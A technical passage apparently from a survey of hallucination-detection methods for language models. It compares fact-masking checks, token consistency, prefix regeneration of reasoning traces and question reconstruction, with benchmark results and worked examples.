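| WebQA | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
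| WikiBio | – | – | – | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

ConFactCheck had the best score in three of the eight comparisons and tied for the best in one. SelfCheck-Prompt beat it in the other four, including both comparisons on WikiBio, the only dataset of longer texts.

These numbers look better than they are because hallucinations were common, which raises the AUC-PR expected by chance. In a separate test on three Phi-3 models, between 46% and 69% of the answers were hallucinated. The smallest model hallucinated on 69% of the HotpotQA questions, and ConFactCheck's AUC-PR there was 0.74, only slightly above the chance level of 0.69. On NQ Open with the middle-sized model, its AUC-PR was 0.73, compared with a chance level of 0.58.

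On NQ Open, ConFactCheck needed an average of 3.8 model calls per answer, one for each fact and one for the judge. With Llama, this took 9.5 seconds, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheck-Prompt and 4.9 for INSIDE. But SelfCheck-Prompt drew 20 samples. On WebQA, it scored the same with five samples and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 8.8 for ConFactCheck.

Without the confidence test, the AUC-PR on Llama fell from 0.66 to 0.56 on WebQA and from 0.73 to 0.66 on NQ Open, while Qwen's scores fell by no more than 0.03. When the researchers removed random words instead of named entities, no score changed by more than 0.02, possibly because a question about almost any word in a short answer leads back to the same claim. Having Qwen check Llama's answers, or the reverse, also made little difference.

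Some of the answers counted as false alarms contained real errors. Asked which White House office building was once the State, War, and Navy Building, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but the dataset counted the answer as correct because the question asked only for the name.

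Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on biographies and on texts about science and geography. Asking about single claims gave an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65, while comparing the claims with freshly sampled texts gave 0.67 to 0.79. A typical text contained about 25 claims, and they put each question to the model six times, so checking one text took roughly 175 calls.

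Unlike ConFactCheck, the version by Bouchard and colleagues measures how well the new answers agree with each other and leaves out the original claim, which probably lowered its score. Suppose a text wrongly dates a building to 1952, and the model answers "1888" every time a tester asks for the date. ConFactCheck flags the date. Farquhar and colleagues count the original as one of four answers, which gives an entropy of 0.56, compared with a maximum of 1.39 when all four differ. In the version by Bouchard and colleagues, the false date passes because the new answers agree perfectly.

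### A worked example

Suppose a chat model writes: "Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen. He received the Ravnholt Medal in 1974." The birthplace is correct, and the medal is made up for this example. The tester records where each fact stands in the text, puts Utzon's name in place of "He" when writing the questions, and gets these hypothetical answers:

| Fact removed | Question | New answer | Flag |
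|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Where was Jørn Utzon born? | Copenhagen, Denmark | No |
| Ravnholt Medal | Which award did Jørn Utzon receive in 1974? | The Royal Gold Medal | Yes |
| 1974 | In what year did Jørn Utzon receive the Ravnholt Medal? | 1982 | Yes |

The first sentence scores 0 and the second scores 1. The tester uses the recorded positions to highlight only "Ravnholt Medal" and "1974". The new answers are not corrections. Utzon did receive the Royal Gold Medal, but in 1978.

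The table leaves out Utzon's name, which ConFactCheck would also have tagged. The matching question, "Who was born in Copenhagen?", has many right answers. If the model answered Niels Bohr, it would be correct, but the mismatch with Utzon's name would raise the true sentence's score from 0 to 0.5.

The question about the year also assumes that the claim about the medal is true. If the model had guessed 1974, the date would have passed the check even though the whole sentence is false.

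### Marking spans in the Zurich system

Researchers test flags like these by comparing them with the passages that human annotators marked. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked by both divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators had marked "Ravnholt Medal in 1974", the flags in the example would score 18/22, or 82%. If they had started at "received", the same flags would score 51%. Flagging the entire biography would score 30% against the shorter passage, so a method can get a low IoU without locating the error at all.

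SemEval-2025 Task 3 was a competition in marking the hallucinated parts of answers in 14 languages. *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) describes the University of Zurich's entry, which works at the level of tokens. The method is a form of repeated sampling, since it doesn't remove anything, but it addresses the same problem of finding the wrong words within an answer.

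The system has a model answer the original question again, at least 30 times in the standard setup. An alignment program pairs each token of the original answer with the most similar token in each new one. The token's consistency score is its median similarity across the new answers. Tokens that score below a threshold count as hallucinated, and the system marks a whole word if most of its tokens do. The researchers set a separate threshold for each model that had written answers, using about 25 labeled examples per language.

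They tried this with new answers from the model that had written the original and with new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. They also simply had GPT-4o-mini mark the false passages. Four of the languages had no labeled examples, so the thresholds for them came from other languages or models. The table gives mean IoU:

| Method | Ten languages with labeled examples | Four languages without |
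|---|---|---|
| Mark everything | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Consistency, same model | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| Consistency, GPT-4o-mini | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini marks passages directly | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini writes five answers, then marks passages | 51.7% | 49.9% |

Checking against the same model was barely better than marking everything, and it was worse in Chinese and Swedish. Using the stronger model improved results by 6 points where the researchers could set thresholds properly and by 13 where they couldn't. Even so, GPT-4o-mini did better on average when it marked the passages itself. The exceptions were Finnish and French, where consistency with GPT-4o-mini reached 60% and 57%, compared with 54% and 49% for the best prompt.

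The writing model's size also seems to matter. When the writing model had more than eight billion parameters, checking against the same model almost always beat prompting GPT-4o-mini. Wastl and colleagues advise caution about this finding because the groups were small and uneven.

Comparing whole answers can make a fact look inconsistent just because the new answer leaves it out. If a new biography of Utzon covered only his buildings, for example, "Copenhagen" would have no real counterpart in it. Asking about one fact at a time avoids this problem. *HalluEntity* (2025) allows larger tests of span-level methods, with 18,785 labeled entities from biographies written by ChatGPT. In its tests of uncertainty scores from 17 models, methods that consider a token's context did better overall.

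### How much to remove

The removed text should have only one correct replacement. *FAITH* (2025), a benchmark built by masking parts of financial reports, excludes sentences like one saying that the company's ____ "has improved", because revenue, profit margin and cash flow would all fit. It also requires the surrounding text and tables to contain enough information to work out the missing part. When a check relies on the model's memory instead, the fact should be one the model could plausibly have learned.

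Very small pieces often fail the first requirement. Bouchard and colleagues use the example claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a question about her profession has several correct answers. Asking whether she was an actor avoids that problem but gives the answer away. A question built from a sentence listing all her professions works better because only the full list is correct. In their experiments, questions about whole sentences did better than questions about single claims in seven of ten comparisons, even though errors are generally harder to detect at sentence level.

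Larger pieces make the flags less precise. In the World Cup example, the list of years is a single fact, so the flag covers the correct years, 1978 and 1986, as well as the wrong one.

The tester also has to remove exactly what the model wrote. A language model that extracts the claims may correct an error while rephrasing, and the check then tests a statement that isn't in the answer. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the extracting model to copy claims word for word.

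### How much surrounding text to show

A question with too little context can be ambiguous. One of ConFactCheck's generated questions was "Who was the building named after?" Without the original text, there is no way to identify the building, so the model may fail to restore a correct fact, which lowers r_C. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a larger question-writing model could help, but they consider the benefit too small to justify the extra resources.

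Showing the whole answer with the fact blanked out would make the subject clear again, but other sentences may reveal the missing fact, as with masked tokens. If the Utzon biography also described the Ravnholt jury's praise for his work, the model would repeat the invented prize and it would look confirmed, which raises r_W. A sensible compromise is to include the subject's full name and any detail needed to make the question specific, but leave out the answer's other claims.

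Even a question with a clear subject may not single out the removed fact. Gupta and colleagues describe a hypothetical check of the true statement that Argentina won the World Cup in 2022. One generated question asks when Argentina won the World Cup, and the model correctly lists 1978, 1986 and 2022. The judge counts this as a mismatch with "2022". The confidence test then flags "Argentina" as well, so two of the three facts in a true sentence are flagged. Asking for Argentina's most recent win as of 2022 would have avoided the first error.

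### When the judge gets the match wrong

A judge can also mistake a difference in wording or detail for a contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. Their method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported a confabulation.

On 75 answers, ConFactCheck's judge agreed with a human about whether facts matched in roughly 90% of cases. Errors at that rate matter. If a judge rejects a share a of true matches and accepts a share b of true mismatches, the measured gap between the reproduction rates shrinks to

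(r_C − r_W) × (1 − a − b)

When r_C = 0.9 and r_W = 0.4, a judge that errs 10% of the time in each direction reduces the measured gap between them from 0.5 to 0.4 and the AUROC of a yes-or-no check from 0.75 to 0.70.

A simpler judge may do nearly as well when the facts are short. Gupta and colleagues also tried accepting a match when the word overlap exceeded a fixed threshold. With Llama, the strictest threshold they tried gave an AUC-PR of 0.66 on NQ Open, 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.57 on WebQA, compared with 0.66, 0.79 and 0.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's judgments without the confidence test. Word overlap is free and repeatable, but it fails to match "UCLA" with "University of California, Los Angeles".

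## Cutting an answer short and regenerating the rest

To check a long calculation, the tester can keep the opening of the model's working, have the model write the rest again, and see whether it reaches the same answer. Iwase and colleagues call this prefix consistency. Asking for a single fact does little to check such a calculation, because the final answer depends on every step before it.

### How prefix consistency works

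The method requires a reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer. A program cuts the trace after a fixed share of its tokens, normally 75%, and the model continues from there to a new final answer. The program compares only the final answers, so the new working may take a different route.

The check needs no token probabilities, but the tester must be able to see the trace and make the model continue from the middle of it. Many commercial models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, so the method can't be used on them. Rewriting the last quarter should add about 25% to the computation needed for a trace. It added 25 to 34% on four of the five models in the study. On Ministral3-14B it added 49 to 60%, so the new endings were about twice as long as the originals.

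Iwase and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on olympiad-style science problems from FrontierScience-Olympiad and on three mathematics competitions, HMMT February 2026, AIME 2025 and Brumo 2025. They sampled 128 traces per problem, or 64 with Ministral3-14B. The table shows the percentage of right answers that reappeared after regeneration, then the percentage of wrong answers that did. Both are averaged over the problems on which a model gave at least one right and one wrong answer.

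| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

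The check's error rates can differ between benchmarks even with the same model. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, flagging every changed answer would catch 78% of the wrong answers but also flag 34% of the right ones. On AIME, it would catch 38% of the wrong answers and flag fewer than 5% of the right ones.

The model reproduced its right answers more often on easy problems, which it usually solved, than on hard ones. Difficulty had much less effect on how often it reproduced its wrong answers. False alarms are therefore concentrated on hard problems. The model also tended to reproduce wrong answers more often in mathematics than in science. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may be miscalculations that fit the rest of the working, while scientific errors may come from vaguer gaps in knowledge, but they did not test this.

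A changed answer is a sign that the original may be wrong, but the new answer isn't a reliable replacement. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the new answers were right about as often as the original ones.

### How well it detects wrong answers

The researchers compared prefix consistency with five other signals. Three use the model's token probabilities and two use self-rating, in which the model judges its own answer. Each cell in this table gives the AUROC of prefix consistency, then that of the best of the five rivals:

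| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.58 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.48 |

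Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 settings. Its advantage was largest on Ministral3-14B, where all three token-probability signals scored between 0.32 and 0.42. An AUROC below 0.5 means the model was more confident, on average, in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The clearest counterexample is Nemotron2-9B, for which self-rating beat prefix consistency by 0.08 to 0.09 on three of the four benchmarks. On the science problems, this model reproduced 45.0% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones, so reproducing an answer was only weak evidence that it was right. A tester therefore has to measure both rates for each model.

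These AUROC values compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. Someone checking a chatbot usually has one answer to each of many different questions, so the values don't directly predict performance for that use. The calculation also leaves out problems on which all of a model's sampled answers were wrong, where stable errors are especially likely. For Ministral3-14B on the science benchmark, this removed 53 problems and left 47.

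On three of the benchmarks, each model itself judged whether two differently written answers were equivalent. To check this grading, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers of four models, which changed 9 to 17% of the right-or-wrong labels on the science problems and fewer than 4% on HMMT and Brumo. Prefix consistency still beat the best rival in the same nine settings and trailed in the other three. Its AUROC on the science problems rose for every model, from 0.63 to 0.73 for Nemotron3-30B, so weak grading had hidden part of the signal.

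### Using reproduced answers in a vote

Iwase and colleagues developed the signal mainly to improve majority voting, where a model solves a problem many times and the most frequent answer is chosen. In their method, if regeneration gives the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If the answer changes, the old and new answers each get a smaller vote, one eighth in the variant that did best on the hardest problems.

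Suppose a model solves a problem ten times, giving the right answer four times and the same wrong answer six times. An ordinary vote would pick the wrong answer. When each trace is cut short and regenerated, three of the four right traces and two of the six wrong ones reach the same answer as before, and each counts as one full vote for it. The remaining five switch answers, and each counts as one eighth of a vote for both. The right answer wins by 3.625 votes to 2.625.

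The traces that switch always cancel out when there are two possible answers, so only the reproduced answers decide the vote. If π is the probability that a single trace is right, a large vote finds the right answer when π × r_C is greater than (1 − π) × r_W. Rearranged, the condition is

π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on the science problems, the threshold is 22.3 / (66.0 + 22.3), or about 25%, whereas an ordinary vote between two answers needs more than 50%. For Nemotron2-9B on the same problems, the threshold is 45%, which leaves little room for improvement, and its weighted vote did no better than an ordinary one.

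The theorem assumes exactly two possible answers, which is rarely true of open-ended problems. It also applies to one problem at a time, while the published rates are averages. A problem the model solves only 25% of the time is hard, so its r_C is probably below the average of 66%. If r_C were 35%, with r_W unchanged, the threshold would rise to 39%.

With more than two possible answers, a trace has to be more likely to give the right answer and reproduce it than to do so with any particular wrong answer. The researchers found that this was true for 64% of the science problems that had both right and wrong traces with GPT-OSS-120B, and 36% with Nemotron2-9B.

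Ordinary voting becomes more accurate as traces are added, then levels off. To cover 99% of the distance from a single trace's accuracy to that plateau, ordinary voting used a median of 4.6 times as many tokens as weighted voting, and 21 times as many in the most favorable case for weighted voting. But ordinary voting makes its last gains very slowly. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, it used 45,000 tokens to cover the first 75% of the distance and 2.5 million to cover 99%. The difference between the methods was smaller at the 75% mark, where weighted voting used about two thirds as many tokens as ordinary voting.

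Weighted voting improved accuracy modestly. With a million tokens, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the science problems from 49.5% to 50.8%. Ministral3-14B gained more on AIME, from 56.9% to 61.6% with five million tokens. For Nemotron3-30B on AIME, where a single trace was already right 90% of the time, the weighted vote needed more tokens than the ordinary vote.

### Early mistakes and the position of the cut

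If the tester removes the part of the answer that contains a mistake, the model can redo that step correctly. But an autoregressive model will usually build on a mistake in the kept part, as it does on any earlier text, and reach the same wrong answer.

In *Prefix-Denoising Consistency*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the cut removed a mistake. The model was asked which way a figure skater faces after she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. It began correctly by subtracting full turns of 360 degrees, but got a remainder of 150 degrees and answered "south". When it regenerated the ending, it found the correct remainder of 90 degrees and answered "east". If the cut had come after the wrong remainder, the model would probably have answered "south" again.

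Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, measured how the chance of recovery changes along a failed trace. They took wrong Qwen3-4B solutions to AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they present, the model often reached the correct answer from early cuts, but at some later point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

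Even a short wrong opening can lower the accuracy of the regenerated answer. In *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025), models continued from the first 15% of an earlier answer. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by as much as 27.5% when that answer was wrong and rose by up to 20.2% when it was right. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) calls this the "prefix dominance trap" and reports a gap of about 20 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The gap shrank to 8 points when the model could also use parallel attempts at the same problem. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), five models continued from 10% to 90% of a wrong trace on 131 mathematics questions. Accuracy fell for all five as the kept share grew.

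The examples in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggest why more reasoning often doesn't help. Once a wrong assumption is in the text, the model tends to justify it in later steps instead of revising it. But when researchers inserted errors into reasoning traces in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models corrected them in 27% of cases as they continued. Models may find their own errors harder to notice than inserted ones, and the same caveat applies to the planted errors in the masking experiments.

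Adding a word such as "wait" after the cut does not seem to solve the problem. Jeon and colleagues tried this, along with longer instructions and irrelevant words such as "turtle", and the success rate stayed close to that of an ordinary continuation. The same text worked much better when they ended the model's turn and sent it as a new user message. A tester could use this method to lower r_W, but it might also make the model abandon right answers. Jeon and colleagues limited that risk with a small classifier that selected the answers most likely to be wrong.

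Moving the cut earlier also releases the model from more of its mistakes, at the price of removing correct steps that would have guided it back to a right answer. Iwase and colleagues measured both effects on GPT-OSS-20B. Each cell again gives the percentage of right answers that came back, then the percentage of wrong ones:

| Share kept | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
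| 75% | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| 50% | 48.1 / 8.6 | 67.8 / 18.1 | 78.6 / 28.6 | 74.8 / 18.3 |
| 25% | 45.0 / 5.9 | 60.2 / 12.3 | 73.0 / 17.1 | 67.6 / 16.5 |

Both rates fell on every benchmark as the cut moved earlier. The gap between them was widest with 75% of the trace kept on the science problems, 50% on HMMT and Brumo, and 25% on AIME. The choice of cut changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.06, but it had a larger effect on how strongly reproduction indicated a right answer. On AIME, reproduction roughly doubled the odds that an answer was right when the model kept 75% of the trace, and more than quadrupled them when it kept 25%. But the share of right answers that were not reproduced rose from 12% to 27%. An early cut also takes more compute, because the model has to write a longer ending.

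### A version for diffusion models

Ichihara and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion language models. Their program keeps the opening of a finished answer, masks the rest, and has the model fill it in again. It does this three times, with keep rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and returns the most frequent of the three new answers, without counting the original. If all three differ, it returns the one from the keep rate of 0.1.

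The method is thus meant to improve answers rather than flag them. It raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. A tester who wants a warning can instead count how often the original answer comes back in the same three runs.

Regenerating three times and requiring the answer to return at least twice could improve the check. If r_C is 0.9, r_W is 0.4 and the three runs are independent, the probability of returning at least twice is 0.97 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The AUROC of the yes-or-no check then rises from 0.75 to 0.81. But if r_W is 0.4 because four in ten errors always return and the others never do, extra runs don't help catch the errors that always return.

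The researchers tested Dream-7B, LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5 on two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and two sets of commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA). They compared the method with a majority vote over four independent answers, which required more computation. With answers of up to 128 tokens, the method was more accurate in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, tied in one and lost in one. Its average lead was 2.1 percentage points.

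The independent answers were a weak baseline because the models sampled at a temperature of 0.2. Diffusion models do well at low temperatures, but their repeated answers tend to be almost identical. On GSM8K, four independent answers from Dream-7B raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 64.2%, while regeneration from the three openings raised it to 66.0%. At a temperature of 1.0, regeneration's average lead grew to 5.0 points, partly because full answers became less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, however, all three models did better at this temperature with four independent answers than with regeneration.

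The largest gain at the lower temperature came from LLaDA-1.5 on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 65.9% when the model generated the whole answer at once. When it generated blocks of 32 tokens, its first answers were 72.3% accurate, and regeneration raised this to 73.9%. Much of the larger gain may therefore have made up for the lower accuracy of generating the whole answer at once.

### Choosing a keep rate

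Results for Dream-7B on MATH-500 show the effect of the keep rate. The model used an alternative rule for the order in which it filled masked positions, and only 88 of its 500 first answers were right. The percentages that Ichihara and colleagues report imply that 308 others were wrong but readable by their program. The remaining outputs contained no readable answer.

| Keep rate | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | Share right among answers that came back | Share wrong among answers that changed |
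|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 12.7% | 54% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | 17.5% | 51% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 95.5% | 64.6% | 30% | 96% |

At a keep rate of 0.9, a changed answer was almost certainly wrong, but the check missed nearly two thirds of the wrong answers because the model regenerated them unchanged. A tester who can tolerate few false alarms might accept this. At 0.1, the check caught 87% of the wrong answers but also flagged about half of the right ones, which would suit someone willing to discard good answers. The gap between the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers flagged was widest at 0.5, where the AUROC of a yes-or-no check was 0.74, compared with 0.69 at 0.1 and 0.65 at 0.9.

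These numbers don't carry over even to the same model with its usual filling rule. With that rule, 36% of Dream-7B's first answers were right, and far more of the wrong ones came back:

| Keep rate | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 78.3% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 92.2% | 74.1% | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 97.8% | 91.5% | 0.53 |

The middle keep rate was again the best of the three, but the check was now weak at every setting. Most of the errors returned even after the tester removed 90% of the answer, probably because a low temperature, like greedy decoding, leads the model to repeat its earlier choices. The strength of the perturbation therefore depends on how much the model's choices can vary as well as on how much text the tester removes.

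The best keep rate also depends on how the model generates text. When the two LLaDA models generated text in blocks of 32 tokens, the gap was widest at a keep rate of 0.1 in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and answer length. Generating in blocks is closer to autoregressive generation, so a kept opening may constrain the ending more strongly. A tester should try several keep rates on labeled examples, using the same model, temperature and filling rule as the intended application.

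### From reasoning errors to invented facts

Both prefix studies measured wrong answers to reasoning problems, not invented facts in prose. An arithmetic slip can disappear when the model repeats the step, because the problem contains everything needed for the right answer. A model that doesn't know a person's birthplace can't work it out from the question, and neither study shows how often the model would invent the same birthplace again. An AUROC of about 0.7 on competition problems is therefore not an estimate of how well the method would detect errors in biographies or medical advice.

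The commonsense questions come closest to testing knowledge, but the signal on them was often weak. When the diffusion models worked on whole answers at once, the gap at a keep rate of 0.5 was 4 to 13 points (AUROC 0.52 to 0.56). In a few cases, wrong answers came back slightly more often than right ones. Part of the reason is that StrategyQA offers only two options, so a wrong answer can easily come back by chance. Writing in blocks gave larger gaps on CommonsenseQA, of 21 to 29 points at a keep rate of 0.1.

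Ordinary prose also lacks a final answer that depends on everything before it. In a mathematical solution, a new result can expose a mistake anywhere in the removed part. In a biography cut at 75%, the check covers only the facts in the last quarter, and any invented award or date in the kept part becomes input for the continuation. The tester could make a separate cut just before each claim, but a text with 25 claims would then need 25 continuations. Many of these might not mention the fact being checked, as Farquhar and colleagues found when they considered regenerating biographies sentence by sentence.

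## Rebuilding the question from the answer

An answer such as "Canberra" is too short to test by cutting off its ending or hiding a word. The tester can instead remove the question and have a model write a new one that fits the answer. The answer is suspect if the new question differs in meaning from the original.

### How InterrogateLLM works

Yehuda and colleagues designed their method, InterrogateLLM, for prompts that contain a few example questions with answers. A user might, for instance, ask for the capital of Australia in a prompt that also contains examples about France and Japan.

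1. The model reads the examples and the question, and answers "The capital is Canberra."
2. A program reverses each example, so that "The capital is Paris" now comes before "What is the capital of France?" It puts the new answer at the end.
3. A model continues the pattern by writing a question for the new answer. It does this five times. The tester can use the model that gave the answer, a different model, or several models that write five questions each.
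4. An embedding model turns the original question and the rebuilt ones into vectors, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings.
5. The program averages the cosine similarity between the original question and each rebuilt one. It flags the answer if the average is below 0.91.

With q for the vector of the original question and q*_k for that of the k-th of n rebuilt questions, the reconstruction score is

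score = (1/n) Σ_k cos(q, q*_k)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The algorithm flags low scores, but one sentence in the paper mistakenly gives high scores as the warning sign.

In a hypothetical case, the five similarities are 0.98, 0.97, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. Their average is 0.894, so the program flags the answer. If it used the highest value instead, one reconstruction that happened to match closely would be enough for the answer to pass. On questions about film casts, averaging gave a mean AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.782 for the highest value.

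The researchers also raised the temperature in equal steps from 0.6 on the first attempt to 0.92 on the last, because some models otherwise wrote the same question every time. This increased the mean AUROC on film casts from 0.803 to 0.813 but made little difference on the other two datasets.

The threshold of 0.91 comes from pairs of Quora questions, where it best separated pairs with the same meaning from other pairs. A threshold chosen to identify paraphrases may not be the best one for separating right answers from wrong ones.

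### Results on GPT-3 and Llama 2

Yehuda and colleagues asked GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models for the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. They labeled the answers by comparing them with the datasets. An answer about a book had to have both the right author and the right year. For a film, they divided the number of names shared by the answer and the recorded cast by the number of distinct names across the two lists, and counted a result below 80% as a hallucination.

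The table compares InterrogateLLM with SelfCheckGPT, a repeated-sampling method, and with a baseline that skips the rebuilding and measures the cosine similarity between the question and the answer. The last four columns give AUROC:

| Task and answering model | Wrong answers | Question against answer | SelfCheckGPT | Same model rebuilds | All three models rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-3 | 37% | 0.709 | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
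| Films, Llama 2 7B | 87% | 0.770 | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Films, Llama 2 13B | 72% | 0.728 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Books, GPT-3 | 38% | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Books, Llama 2 7B | 66% | 0.641 | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Books, Llama 2 13B | 58% | 0.600 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |
| Capitals, Llama 2 7B | 25% | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.951 |
| Capitals, Llama 2 13B | 60% | 0.966 | 0.934 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

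GPT-3 made no mistakes on capitals, so AUROC can't be calculated there. When a Llama model rebuilt the questions for its own answers about films and books, the check scored at most 0.02 higher than SelfCheckGPT, and in one case it scored lower. Using all three models gave clearer gains. Yehuda and colleagues found that a model sometimes made up an answer and then rebuilt the original question from it, and that adding other models made this less common.

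The results on capitals are weak evidence about rebuilding the question. Comparing the question directly with the answer already gave an AUROC of at least 0.95, probably because the embedding model itself associates countries with their capitals.

The labels for films are also rough. One of the paper's sample answers lists 26 cast members for *Jumanji*. If the recorded cast were that long, a model that correctly named ten actors would score 10/26, or 38%, and count as hallucinating. Some of the 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers that were counted as wrong may therefore be accurate but incomplete. An answer that listed all ten members of a cast and one invented name would score 91% and count as right. Yehuda and colleagues report that their method misses such additions because the real names are enough to identify the film.

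The main claimed advantage of rebuilding the question is that it may catch mistakes SelfCheckGPT misses. SelfCheckGPT samples new answers to the original question, and in experiments the model often repeated its mistake, so SelfCheckGPT accepted it. Writing a question from an answer is a different task, so the model may not make the same mistake.

### Tests on newer models

These models are now several generations old. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared InterrogateLLM with other detectors on eight newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The seven benchmarks covered factual questions, questions about a passage, arithmetic, programming and tasks for software agents. InterrogateLLM's average AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.74 across the models. It beat semantic entropy on all eight, but only by 0.005 to 0.022. Its lead was largest on programming, where it averaged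 0.037, and was only 0.005 on the general knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Deng and colleagues' own detector, which they trained on the internal states of other models, scored 0.79 to 0.83.

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result on questions from the *Jeopardy!* quiz show. InterrogateLLM had an F1 score of 0.427, compared with 0.651 for SelfCheckGPT. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method flags. It depends on the threshold, so a badly placed threshold may explain part of the gap. But the questions are also unusually hard to rebuild, since many of them identify their answer through indirect hints. A clue might describe a president by an obscure episode in his youth, and a model given only his name is unlikely to generate a question about that episode.

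### Answers that repeat the question

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia with "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A second model can turn this sentence into "What is the capital of Australia?" from its wording alone, without any facts about Australia. The rebuilt question is identical to the original, so the similarity is 1 and the false answer passes. If the answer had been just "Sydney", the second model might have produced "What is the largest city in Australia?", and the lower similarity could have exposed the error.

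The sample answers that Yehuda and colleagues give mostly avoid this problem. For example, "The capital is Canberra" leaves out the country, and "The author is Carlo D'Este, and it was published in 1991" leaves out the title. Chat models often repeat the subject of a question in their answers, so the method may do worse on ordinary conversations than it did in these tests.

Answers that repeat the question weaken the check even when they are a minority. Suppose r_C is 0.8 and r_W is 0.3 for answers that don't repeat the question, which gives a yes-or-no check an AUROC of 0.75. If 40% of both right and wrong answers repeat the question and always lead back to it, r_C rises to 0.88 and r_W to 0.58, and the AUROC falls to 0.65.

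The simplest remedy is to remove the repeated wording before rebuilding the question. A program can delete the words that the answer shares with the question, or the tester can ask for answers in a fixed form, as in the examples about capitals. Deleting words takes almost no effort but can make an answer unintelligible. Asking for a fixed form changes how the model answers, so the test may no longer apply to the text a user would have received.

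Neither approach helps with yes-or-no questions. "Yes" alone could answer almost any such question, while "Yes, Utzon was Danish" contains the whole question. A better test is to ask for the fact directly, as in "What nationality was Jørn Utzon?"

### Answers that fit many questions

A correct answer can also fail the check because it contains too little information. Asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympic Games, a model correctly answers "Paris". When a model then writes a question for "Paris", it will probably ask for the capital of France. If it does so all five times, the check flags a correct answer. More attempts don't help, because nothing in the answer points to the Olympics.

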